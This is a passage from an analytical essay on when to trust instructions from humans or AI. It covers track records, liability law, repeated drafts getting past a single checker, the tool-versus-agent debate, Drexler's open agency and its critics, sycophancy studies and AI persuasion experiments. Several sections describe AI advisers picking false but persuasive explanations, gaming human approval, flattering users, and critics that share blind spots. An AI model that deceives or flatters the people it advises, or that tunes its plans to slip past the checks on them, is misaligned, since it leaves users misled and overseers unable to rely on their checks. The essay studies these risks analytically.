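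### What there is to know about a source

Real readers have to estimate rates like the 95 and 70 percent in the example. The most useful evidence is a source's track record on similar tasks. Twenty sound plans in a row are strong evidence that a source is like A rather than B, because A would produce such a run 36 percent of the time and B less than 0.1 percent of the time. They are much weaker evidence of whether the source is sound 95 or 99 percent of the time, since a 99 percent source is only about 2.3 times as likely to produce the run. The difference between 95 and 99 percent may not matter for cakes, but it does for chemotherapy, where a patient would want a much longer record.

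A program can build up a long record faster than a doctor can, provided somebody follows up the results. But the record may belong to a version the company has since replaced, or come from tasks that only look similar to the one at hand. An excellent record on proofs that Lean can test is weaker evidence about a model's unformalised proofs, and almost no evidence about its advice on reflux.

It also matters whose record a reader is judging. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions that the keeper of a list of such problems had missed. The model had done a useful literature search, and people at the company had described it wrongly. This should count more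 against OpenAI's announcements than against its proofs. It should also count for less now, because the company's later record is much stronger.

Knowing a source's typical errors also shows a reader where to look. A tired doctor may copy the wrong line from a patient's file, while a language model may include a drug interaction that doesn't exist. A pharmacist with ten minutes to review a treatment plan would therefore check different things depending on which of them wrote it. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a Lean certificate for each. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean verification can't reveal this, so a reader who knew about it would check the bibliography of the next batch.

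Finally, knowing the source can tell a reader what it stands to lose by being wrong. A surgeon who gives reckless advice can lose her licence, whereas an anonymous forum poster loses nothing. A program has no licence or income of its own, but its owner can lose customers or be sued. The threat of loss is weaker evidence than a track record, because an adviser with a lot to lose can still be incompetent. It is most useful when the source has no record yet.

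### Statistical rules and expert judgment

A long line of research on prediction gives little support to the idea that a human source is safer than a machine when a reader knows nothing else about either. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with simple statistical rules at predicting such things as whether a student would do well in training or a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the rules did at least as well as the experts.

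*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with predictions made by mechanical rules. On average, the rules were about 10 percent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the rules clearly beat the experts in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the experts clearly beat the rules in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, they did about equally well. The rules had an advantage whether or not the people making the predictions were experienced. The experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, even though many people would expect talking to the person to give a human the advantage.

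One explanation is that a rule gives the same answer to the same case every time, while an expert's answer may vary with mood, fatigue or the previous patient. Experts also tend to give too much weight to vivid details. But they can notice facts that no rule includes. In Meehl's example, a rule gives a high probability that a man who goes to the cinema every week will go tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But experts make such exceptions too often, overruling good predictions for reasons that turn out not to matter.

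This record is evidence against treating the human source as the safe default, but it doesn't cover chatbots. The rules in these studies had fixed inputs and a defined task, and researchers could compare their predictions with known outcomes. A language model will answer almost any question, and its answer can change when someone asks again, as Haduong and colleagues found with recipes. It may therefore lack the consistency that helped the simpler rules outperform people. Predicting that a patient will relapse is also a narrower task than writing the patient a plan. The studies are a good reason to ask for both advisers' track records, but they give little reason to assume that either adviser is better.

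### Testimony or the reading of an instrument

People can learn that it is cold outside from a friend who says so or from a thermometer. Philosophers call what the friend says testimony, and they disagree about whether a machine's advice is also testimony or is more like a thermometer reading.

Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), argues that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and so gives the listener a kind of reason to believe it that evidence alone does not provide. A photograph may be more accurate than a witness, but it can't be held responsible for being wrong. On this view, a language model that writes "I can assure you this dose is safe" gives no assurance, because there is no speaker to take responsibility for the claim. The sentence is more like an instrument reading, so the reader should ask how accurate the instrument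 is.

Jennifer Lackey puts less weight on the speaker, arguing in *Learning from Words* (2008) that listeners can learn from someone who doesn't believe what she says. She imagines a woman who mistakes deer for horses but, because she lies compulsively, reports seeing deer. Her mistakes and lies cancel out so consistently that her reports about animals are reliable. If Lackey is right, a program's lack of beliefs wouldn't by itself stop people from learning from its words. But she also requires listeners to have their own reasons for thinking a report reliable, so track records and checks still matter.

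Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller take an intermediate position in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020). They use "quasi-testimony" for machine output that works like testimony in some respects, without treating the machine as a speaker like a person.

The comparison with instruments also has a weakness, because nobody can calibrate a language model once for every subject. A thermometer measures one quantity, and its maker can state how far off it may be. A language model gives advice about both reflux and roof repairs, and its error rate on one is no guide to its error rate on the other.

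None of this affects the arithmetic of Bayes' rule. If 95 percent of a source's plans are sound, a patient can be 95 percent confident in one of them, whether it counts as testimony or as a reading. The distinction matters more when there is no record. People accept directions from a stranger in the street partly because the stranger has nothing to gain by lying and would be embarrassed to be caught out. They have no similar reason to trust an instrument that nobody has tested. (Accepting moral claims on another's word raises further difficulties, even when the other is reliable.)

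A person or company can also vouch for a machine's output. If a clinic prints a program's plan on its own letterhead, the patient has the clinic's word and can reasonably ask whether anyone there read the plan. Mathematicians have become careful about vouching for such output. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports on three computer scientists who agreed to examine another of OpenAI's results, a disproof of a well-known hypothesis about how fast computers can solve certain problems. They stressed in an open letter that their participation did not certify the result. The day before the announcement, an independent advisory panel had warned that companies gain "borrowed reputation" when they choose in advance which experts will receive their results.

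### Liability for wrong advice

Courts can hold somebody liable for a machine's words, whatever philosophers decide about testimony. The prospect of paying for mistakes gives the source, or its owner, a reason to take more care, which should make the advice sounder. If the advice still fails, compensation reduces the follower's loss.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled on wrong advice from the airline's chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could book a flight immediately and apply later for the cheaper bereavement fare. The airline's policy, which was on another page of its website, didn't allow this. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website,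 and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another, and in effect let Moffatt treat the chatbot's answer as the airline's word. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and liability may be a weak incentive to fix errors when each customer loses so little. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers a year and each loses $650. A company that had to pay the full $650,000 would have good reason to fix the program. If only one customer in fifty claims, the company pays $13,000 and may decide that a repair isn't worth the money.

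The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with more serious harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws, and the directive covers products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

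An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The harm must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used professionally, even if it is also used privately. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a European in Moffatt's position would have to rely on other law.

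The directive is less clear about advice that is wrong. In *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column gave the treatment time as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the instructions suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise states that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product.

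If a health app gave the same horseradish advice, the injured reader could argue that the software was defective, and the developer could reply that the software worked and only the information was wrong. The directive doesn't explicitly say which of them would be right, so courts will probably have to decide. If the reader won, two people could follow the same instructions and suffer the same burns, but only the one who got them from a program could claim under the directive without proving fault.

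## Instructions selected to win approval

The pharmacist in the earlier example rejected 80 percent of unsound plans, and her approval raised the chance that a plan from source B was sound from 70 to 91.3 percent. That calculation assumed that B, whether a doctor or a program, sent her one plan for each patient. If B can keep sending plans until she approves one, her approval is much weaker evidence that the plan is sound, even though she reads each plan just as carefully.

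### Ten drafts and one check

Suppose B goes wrong because it can't answer some questions. Every draft it writes is unsound on 30 percent of questions and sound on the rest. For each patient, B writes up to ten drafts, shows them to the pharmacist one at a time, and submits the first one she approves.

On a question that B can answer, she is almost certain to approve at least one of the ten. On a question that it can't, she rejects each draft with a probability of 0.8, so the chance that she rejects all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. An unsound draft therefore gets through on 89 percent of those questions, compared with 20 percent when B had only one try. The chance that a submitted plan is sound is now:

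0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.89) ≈ 72 percent

Out of 1,000 patients, 700 get a sound plan, about 268 get an unsound one and 32 get nothing. The pharmacist's approval therefore raises the chance that a plan is sound by only about two percentage points, from 70 percent to 72 percent. With more drafts, the increase would be even smaller.

If source A does the same, and can't answer 5 percent of questions, about 95.5 percent of its submitted plans are sound. A single check had narrowed the gap between the two sources from 25 points to 7.5, but now the gap is back up to about 23.

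These figures assume that B's drafts on any one question are all sound or all unsound. If every draft had a 70 percent chance of being sound, whatever the question, repeated tries would do no harm, and the first draft to pass would be sound 91.3 percent of the time. The harm comes from questions on which all of B's drafts are unsound, because each rejection leads to another unsound draft.

The example also assumes that the pharmacist's verdicts on the ten drafts are independent. If all ten contain the same wrong dose, and she would catch it either every time or never, ten tries are no more likely to get it past her than one. Real cases are presumably somewhere in between.

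Finally, it assumes that she doesn't know how many drafts came before, which would be evidence of whether the current one is sound. If she approves the first draft, it is sound 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the second and only 14 percent for the third, because she rarely rejects two sound drafts in a row. Two patients could therefore hold identically worded plans, approved by the same pharmacist, and one could have much more reason than the other to trust the plan.

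A better check helps, but repeated tries weaken it too. If the pharmacist approved only 2 percent of unsound plans, 99.1 percent of approved plans would be sound with one draft per question and 92.7 percent with ten.

### Salesmen and flatterers

B could be a person, and B doesn't have to be dishonest. A broker who tries several sales pitches and keeps the one that gets the most signatures may never find out whether the fund he sells is any good. A ruler who dismisses every adviser who contradicts him ends up with advisers who agree with him, and each of them may be sincere. In both cases the advice was selected because somebody approved of it, with little regard for whether it works.

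Approval is a good way to select some instructions. A restaurant that keeps the recipes diners like will have good recipes, because the diners have eaten the food. But the broker's clients sign years before they can see how the fund has done, so whether they sign depends mostly on the pitch. Many countries let buyers cancel a doorstep sale within a few days, so they can judge the offer again after the salesman has gone.

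### The dispute over AI that only advises

Writers on AI risk have debated a more extreme case, in which the adviser is far more capable than the people who judge its plans. Some hoped to avoid the danger of a powerful AI by limiting it to giving advice. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, which was devoted to AI risk, for neglecting this possibility.

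Karnofsky distinguished a "tool" from an "agent". Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and other options that scored well. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program isn't maximising any measure that would rise if drivers accepted its route, so Karnofsky saw no reason for it to trick them. He accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first.

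Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI risk at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that summarising a plan for a person is a hard problem. A chess program can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move is a tree of billions of positions. A more advanced system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. After taking a dozen such answers on faith, people would ask for plans they could understand.

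According to Yudkowsky, that request creates a new problem, because the system now needs a way to score explanations and choose among them. If it scores them by whether the final result is good, a false explanation can win because it leads the listener to do the right thing. For instance, a reflux program scored on healing might exaggerate the danger of stopping the tablets. If it scores them by how happy the listener is, it will tend to choose explanations that please. Yudkowsky calls an instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else "just more English", because somebody still has to turn it into a procedure for choosing what to say.

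He wrote that he had thought about what people gain by approving a machine's suggestion, and how much, but hadn't got far in stating it precisely. He didn't claim that human approval achieves nothing. The ten-draft example gives a small part of an answer by showing how the gain depends on the number of tries and the quality of the check.

### Whether it matters who carries out the plan

The disagreement continued in a 2021 conversation, where Richard Ngo, another researcher on AI risk, suggested to Yudkowsky that solving intellectual problems is less dangerous than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world", since words on a screen can also set off a chain of events. A speaker in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* thinks the problem lies in the difficulty of the search for a plan, though people look for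 it in the AI that decides and acts. If he is right, a system that only outputs plans would have the same problem.

Suppose a clinic asks a program for the plan that will most reduce its average waiting time, and the program compares a million plans. The top-scoring plan might make booking so awkward that the sickest patients give up. If the clinic follows the plan exactly, those patients are just as badly off whether receptionists or a booking program carry it out. The harm occurs because the score leaves something out and the search is thorough enough to find a plan that exploits the omission. A smaller search might have found only an ordinary plan, such as opening half an hour earlier.

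This is the screening-off claim again, with the executor in place of the author. It is limited in the same way, because people don't always carry out plans exactly as written, and some refuse.

People stop many bad plans by refusing to carry them out. In the one-draft example, the pharmacist stops 240 of B's 300 unsound plans. Even when B has ten tries, she stops 32 that a system acting alone would have carried out. The clinic's receptionists might also point out that the new booking rules will keep sick people away, and the developers could then add the missing consideration to the score. An agent that acted within seconds would leave no time for this.

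A defender of tools can also reply that plans become dangerously persuasive only if something selects them for persuasiveness. Karnofsky's tool scores a plan by what would happen if somebody carried it out. It doesn't score the summary by whether the reader approves, so a persuasive summary has no advantage over a dull one. This seems right for a route planner, because it displays a map that a driver can read. It is harder to arrange for a treatment plan, because developers will probably judge explanations by asking readers whether they were helpful. Much of the dispute depends on whether developers can make a system explain its plans well without rewarding it for readers' reactions.

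People might also stop reading the plans. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix without input from the driver, because human advice wouldn't be worth the trouble of getting it. Karnofsky had considered a similar worry, that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would probably ignore other safety advice too.

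### Advisers without aims

Another reply is that an adviser need not have goals. In the 2021 conversation, Ngo argued that systems trained mainly to predict the world would by default lack much of the machinery that humans use to pursue goals. If developers train a system to answer questions, and long-term planning doesn't help with that, the training will do little to develop that skill. Such a system might understand science better than any human and still have no plans for the world.

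Yudkowsky doubted that the abilities can be separated so easily. He compared the hope of doing so to building a system that drives red cars very well but is nowhere near able to drive blue ones. Ngo also saw a bias in the other direction, since people who don't know how different abilities work tend to treat them as one. Neither could point to a system that settled the question.

They were closer on mathematics. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that a program could become superhuman at formal proofs without becoming an agent, and he said that would be much easier to build. He agreed with Ngo that one difference from the rest of science is that a computer can check a formal proof, whereas people have to understand and judge a scientific proposal. If a perfect check approves a proof, it makes no difference how many drafts the program tried first. (A program could still gain by trying several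 versions of the formal statement on a careless reader.)

If Ngo is right, people have less reason to fear deliberate deception. But the ten-draft source had no aims either. It stopped at the first draft that passed, and if that plan was unsound, it was as dangerous to the patient as if someone had meant to fool the pharmacist.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a more detailed proposal, called "Scientist AI," in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system would form theories to explain data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would keep track of their uncertainty. The researchers also suggest using it as a guardrail that judges the proposed actions of other AI systems. Its purpose would be to explain what it observes, and developers would not train it to please or imitate people, so readers' approval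 would play no part in its training.

Some of Yudkowsky's earlier points also apply to this design. Its answers would still affect the world through the people who read them. Science also involves choosing experiments that will distinguish between theories, which he regards as a kind of planning, so a system that could do all of science might need some of the abilities its designers hoped to leave out. Users could also reintroduce selection. If someone asks the system to estimate the chance of success for 10,000 plans and picks the one with the highest estimate, the system is more likely to have overrated that plan than an average one. Honest statements of uncertainty would reduce this problem, but only if they remained accurate for unusual plans.

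### Dividing the work

Developers could split an adviser's job among several AI systems instead of trying to make one adviser trustworthy. Eric Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposes an "open agency" in which several AI models generate plans, separate critics help people compare them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps. Further systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Each task has a budget and a deadline. Very capable models could fill any of these roles. Drexler thinks the arrangement suits large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. He accepts that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks such as driving a car.

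The arithmetic supports this idea up to a point. Suppose B's drafts have to pass two pharmacists, each as good as the first, and their mistakes are independent. An unsound draft then has a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of passing both. Even with ten tries, about 87 percent of submitted plans are sound, compared with 72 percent with one pharmacist. A third raises the figure to about 97 percent. Poor explanations also become easier to deal with, since Drexler treats a badly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection.

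But an open agency also searches through many drafts. Drexler emphasises that most proposals are discarded, so the survivor is whichever one the critics rated highest. Like second and third pharmacists, extra critics add nothing if they share the first one's blind spots, which could easily happen if they are built from the same model or trained on the same data. The developers would also have to avoid training the proposing models on the critics' verdicts, since this would teach those models what these particular critics approve.

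An open agency at least makes such faults easier to find. Its plans and criticisms are recorded. An outsider can also give the critics plans with known flaws and count how many they miss. This is harder with a single system that plans, judges and acts internally.

### Training on approval

Chatbot developers already use people's approval to train models on a large scale. They collect ratings of answers, or ask people which of two answers they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This has made models much more useful, because people often prefer answers that are correct and clear. But they may also like being told they are right.

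Sycophancy is an adviser's tendency to affirm what a person already thinks or wants. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour. In the paper's three experiments, with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

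Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe two experiments in their preprint of the same title. In the first, 804 participants read about a dispute in which online readers had judged one person to be in the wrong. The participants imagined being that person and read an AI response that either affirmed the person's behaviour or agreed with the online readers. In the second, 800 participants discussed a past conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had modified to be either sycophantic or not.

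On seven-point scales, the sycophantic advice raised participants' belief that they were in the right by about 2 points in the first experiment and 1 point in the second. It lowered their willingness to apologise or otherwise make amends by about 1.5 and 0.5 points respectively. Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic responses 9 percent higher in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again.

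Someone seeking advice on a quarrel can judge it at the time only by whether they approve of it, and here people approved more of the advice that made reconciliation less likely. It is less clear whether that advice was wrong. In the second experiment nobody heard the other side of the quarrel, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers measured only intentions, so the results don't show whether anybody later apologised.

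The comparison between models and humans has limits too. In one test, models sided with the writer in 51 percent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum. The researchers chose only posts where the forum's readers had judged against the writer, so the human rate was zero by design, and any mistake by a model counted as siding with the writer. Strangers on Reddit may also be harsher than the writer's friends would be.

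Cheng and colleagues argue that users' positive feedback can make models more sycophantic, and that developers have little incentive to prevent this because sycophancy brings people back. They didn't compare a model trained on approval with one trained without it, so the claim about feedback is an inference from what people preferred. It is plausible because even a slight preference is enough to change a model. Suppose readers choose the affirming answer over the candid one 55 times in 100. A human adviser with a dozen clients would hardly notice. But over 1,000 comparisons, there is a more than 99 percent chance that the affirming answer wins the majority, and a developer who trains the model on the results will make it more affirming, perhaps without intending to.

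A human flatterer learns in roughly the same way, from smiles and return visits, but more slowly and from fewer people. But a researcher can test a model on 2,000 posts before anyone relies on it, and can modify it to be less sycophantic, as Cheng and colleagues did, whereas few people would let a researcher do either to a friend.

### How much a machine can say

A program can write drafts much faster than a salesman can, and it can say far more to each customer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI persuades people better than skilled humans do. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were writing to a human or an AI.

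In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, had a text conversation with a persuader that typically lasted about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

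| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, compared with the control group | How much further AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the last row, 43 of the debaters returned and spent about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They did slightly better than before, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

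The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims was closely related to how far people changed their minds, although this doesn't prove that the extra claims caused the change.

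The number of accurate claims was a poorer predictor than the total number. People also seemed largely unable to notice when a persuader was wrong, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Their judgment was the only check in these conversations, and it did little to separate sound claims from unsound ones. Readers who can't assess 12 claims in 15 minutes are unlikely to do better with 37.

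Most of this concerns opinions about public policy, and agreeing with a policy is different from following a plan. The fourth experiment is closer to following a plan. AI and canvassers from a fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The stakes were low, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the results may differ for large donations or votes. They also instructed the AI to persuade, so the results don't show how often an ordinary chatbot tries to persuade people who ask it for help.

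### Tailoring to one reader

A program could in principle adjust its pitch to the reactions of millions of people at once, drawing on everything each of them has typed. The persuasion experiments give little support to the idea that AI's present advantage comes from this. In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values, or questions and careful listening. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts, and AI's lead over them was 6 points.

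But the persuaders were all strangers to the people they wrote to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a friend or a doctor may be more persuasive than a stranger, so AI may not have the same advantage over advisers people already know and trust. A long-standing adviser also knows which arguments a person finds hard to resist. A program that remembers years of conversations might learn the same thing, but these experiments can't show what it would do with that knowledge.

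The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the change in opinion would therefore have faded during a long cooling-off period. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no longer detectably more generous when they received a new bonus, but the charity kept what they had given the first time.

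## How people act on the same instructions under a human or a machine name

Participants in the persuasion experiments didn't know whether they were writing to a human or an AI, so the AI's name can't explain why it persuaded them more than humans did. Experiments that present the same text under a human or a machine name do test the name's effect, as do some that fix only the process behind the instructions. In these experiments, warehouse workers sped up when they thought a machine was giving the orders, but call-centre employees did worse when they thought a machine was coaching them. In several others, the name made no measurable difference.

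### Work orders in a warehouse

*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 experiment at a warehouse in the network of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Workers there collect goods that customers have ordered from the shelves, using "pick lists" of about 20 items. The researchers randomly divided the workers into two groups for 15 days. One group received its lists from a human distributor, and the other received them from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm to assign them. In fact, the same rule assigned the lists in both groups.

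The workers who thought an algorithm was in charge picked 15.56 to 17.86 percent more efficiently, depending on whether the researchers adjusted for factors like the time of day. They also rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second field experiment with different workers gave similar results.

Fairness is a plausible explanation, because a machine handing out lists, unlike a person, has no friends to save the easy ones for. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the gains were largest among workers who said they cared more about fairness. The warehouse paid by the hour, so picking faster earned them nothing directly.

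If this explanation is right, workers inferred something about favouritism from the label, as well as something about machines. The size of the effect would then depend on how much they distrusted the human. Workers normally took a printed list from a pile on a table, without anyone handing it to them. Both groups were therefore using a new procedure, and the human group may have resented that a manager now seemed to have a say in their workload. The experiment doesn't show that having a machine assign the lists would have worked better than letting workers take them from the pile.

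The two procedures also differed in more than name, since one group dealt with a person each time and the other scanned a barcode.

The researchers caution that they had only 50 workers. They recorded nearly 4,500 pick lists, but 90 lists from one fast worker reveal little about how other people would react. If, for example, workers' usual speeds had a standard deviation of 20 percent, the difference between two groups of 25 would have a standard error of 20 × √(2/25), or about 5.7 points, however many lists each worker completed. A measured gain of 16 percent would then be compatible with a true gain of 5 to 27 percent. The second experiment makes it more likely that the gain is real, but its exact size remains very uncertain.

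### A larger test that found no difference

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, ran an experiment with ten times as many people. They hired 504 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to take a 100-question personality test. Some workers knew that an algorithm would judge whether they had taken the test seriously, and the others knew that a researcher would. A $1.30 bonus depended on this judgment, which the algorithm and the researcher made using the same criteria, such as how much a worker's answers varied.

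Under the algorithm, 63.9 percent of workers took the test seriously, compared with 64.3 percent under the researcher. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in reported effort, enjoyment or freedom of choice. The next day, the researchers deliberately gave half of the returning workers the wrong verdict. Workers who had taken the test seriously but were told they had lost the bonus thought this unfair, and about equally so whether the verdict came from the algorithm or the researcher.

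This makes a large general effect of machine management less likely, but it doesn't contradict the warehouse result. With groups this size, the experiment could have missed a true difference of about eight percentage points, in either direction, in the share of serious workers. The task also took only about 15 minutes, and everyone got the same test. A manager couldn't have favored anyone with an easier one, so workers had less reason to prefer an impartial machine.

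### Better feedback under an unpopular name

A manager deciding whether to bring in a program needs to know how good its instructions are and how people react when told the instructions come from a machine. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) measured both in an experiment at a large financial services company, among employees who phone customers about overdue payments. The 265 employees were new, with an average age of 20 and about three months in the job.

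For a month, each employee made 100 calls a day and received a daily email about the previous day's mistakes, with suggestions for what to say instead. An AI system wrote the feedback for half of the employees, and six experienced managers wrote it for the rest. Regardless of who wrote it, the company told half of the employees that the feedback came from AI and half that it came from a manager. The managers didn't know whether their feedback would be attributed to a manager or to AI. To keep the comparison even, the AI reviewed only five calls per employee per day, as the managers did.

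The table gives the average amount that employees collected per day, in local currency (about seven units to the US dollar).

| Who really wrote the feedback | Employees told "AI" | Employees told "a manager" |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Managers | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Employees collected an average of 12.9 percent more with the AI's feedback than with managers' feedback, as the differences between the table's rows show. The differences between its columns show the label effect. Employees who thought the feedback came from AI collected 5.6 percent less when it did, and 4.7 percent less when managers had written it. A company that replaces managers with AI and tells employees so moves from the bottom right of the table to the top left and gains 6.9 percent. This replacement effect is positive because the benefit of the AI's feedback outweighs the negative label effect.

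The label looks more important next to how much the employees improved. Compared with the month before, those who received AI feedback under a manager's name collected 2,317 more per day, and those who received it under its own name collected 1,811 more. The AI name therefore removed about a fifth of the improvement. For managers' feedback, it cut the improvement from 910 to 380, which is more than half. (New employees would presumably have improved somewhat without any feedback.)

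Tong and colleagues also counted how many of the mistakes employees made in the first week had disappeared by the fourth. The AI found about 24 mistakes per email, and the managers found about 11. Employees who believed a manager had written the AI's feedback corrected 18.4 mistakes on average, while those who knew it came from AI corrected 14.1. This is good evidence that the named source affects how much of the advice people carry out, because the same system advised both groups.

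Surveys suggested two reasons. Employees who were told the feedback came from AI trusted its quality less, and they worried more that AI would replace them. That worry has little to do with the advice, since an employee could think the suggested wording is excellent and still not want to put effort into a job she expects to lose.

The label did less harm among employees who had been with the company longer, and Tong and colleagues suggest that companies might use AI feedback for veterans and human feedback for beginners. But nobody in the experiment had been there for more than seven months, so the result only weakly supports such a policy for employees with many years' service.

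The highest figure in the table is for the employees whom the company deceived, so a company could be tempted to use AI and hide it. Companies may be tempted to do the same in sales. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that a chatbot sold as well as a professional human agent, but that purchases fell once it disclosed that it was a machine. Tong and colleagues accept that employees have a right to know and recommend explaining what the AI is for. If employees found out about the concealment, it might stop working, and they might distrust feedback from real managers too.

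### Medical advice and political messages

In medical experiments by Reis and colleagues, everyone read the same answers about reflux and other conditions, attributed either to a physician or to AI. Participants rated the "AI" answers as less reliable and less empathetic, though just as easy to understand. In the second of the two experiments, with 1,230 people in the UK, participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had been involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a difference of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the physician's name would be more willing than one who saw the AI's name about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the name had no effect.

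Participants trusted AI advice revised by a physician ("human + AI") no more than advice from AI alone, so hospitals may not reassure patients by promising human supervision.

At the end, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers, not knowing that the link was fictitious. Among those who thought a doctor had written the answers, 19.3 percent saved it, compared with 18.5 percent of those who thought an AI had, which is not a significant difference. This shows that lower ratings needn't keep people away from a source, but not that people would follow its advice, since they may want to try a chatbot just out of curiosity.

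The name may also matter less than what the advice recommends. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice modestly more credible when it was attributed to a licensed nurse rather than to AI. Whether the advice seemed intuitive made more difference under either name. This is somewhat concerning because sound medical advice is sometimes counterintuitive.

For political messages, the label seems to have very little effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants then read an AI-written message about the policy and answered again. Some saw it attributed to an "expert AI model", some to a "policy expert", and some with no author named.

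On a 100-point scale, the messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. They moved it 1.04 points less under the AI's name than under the human expert's, but this difference could easily be chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they meant to share it. Of the participants who saw a label, 92 percent believed it, so they hadn't just ignored the labels.

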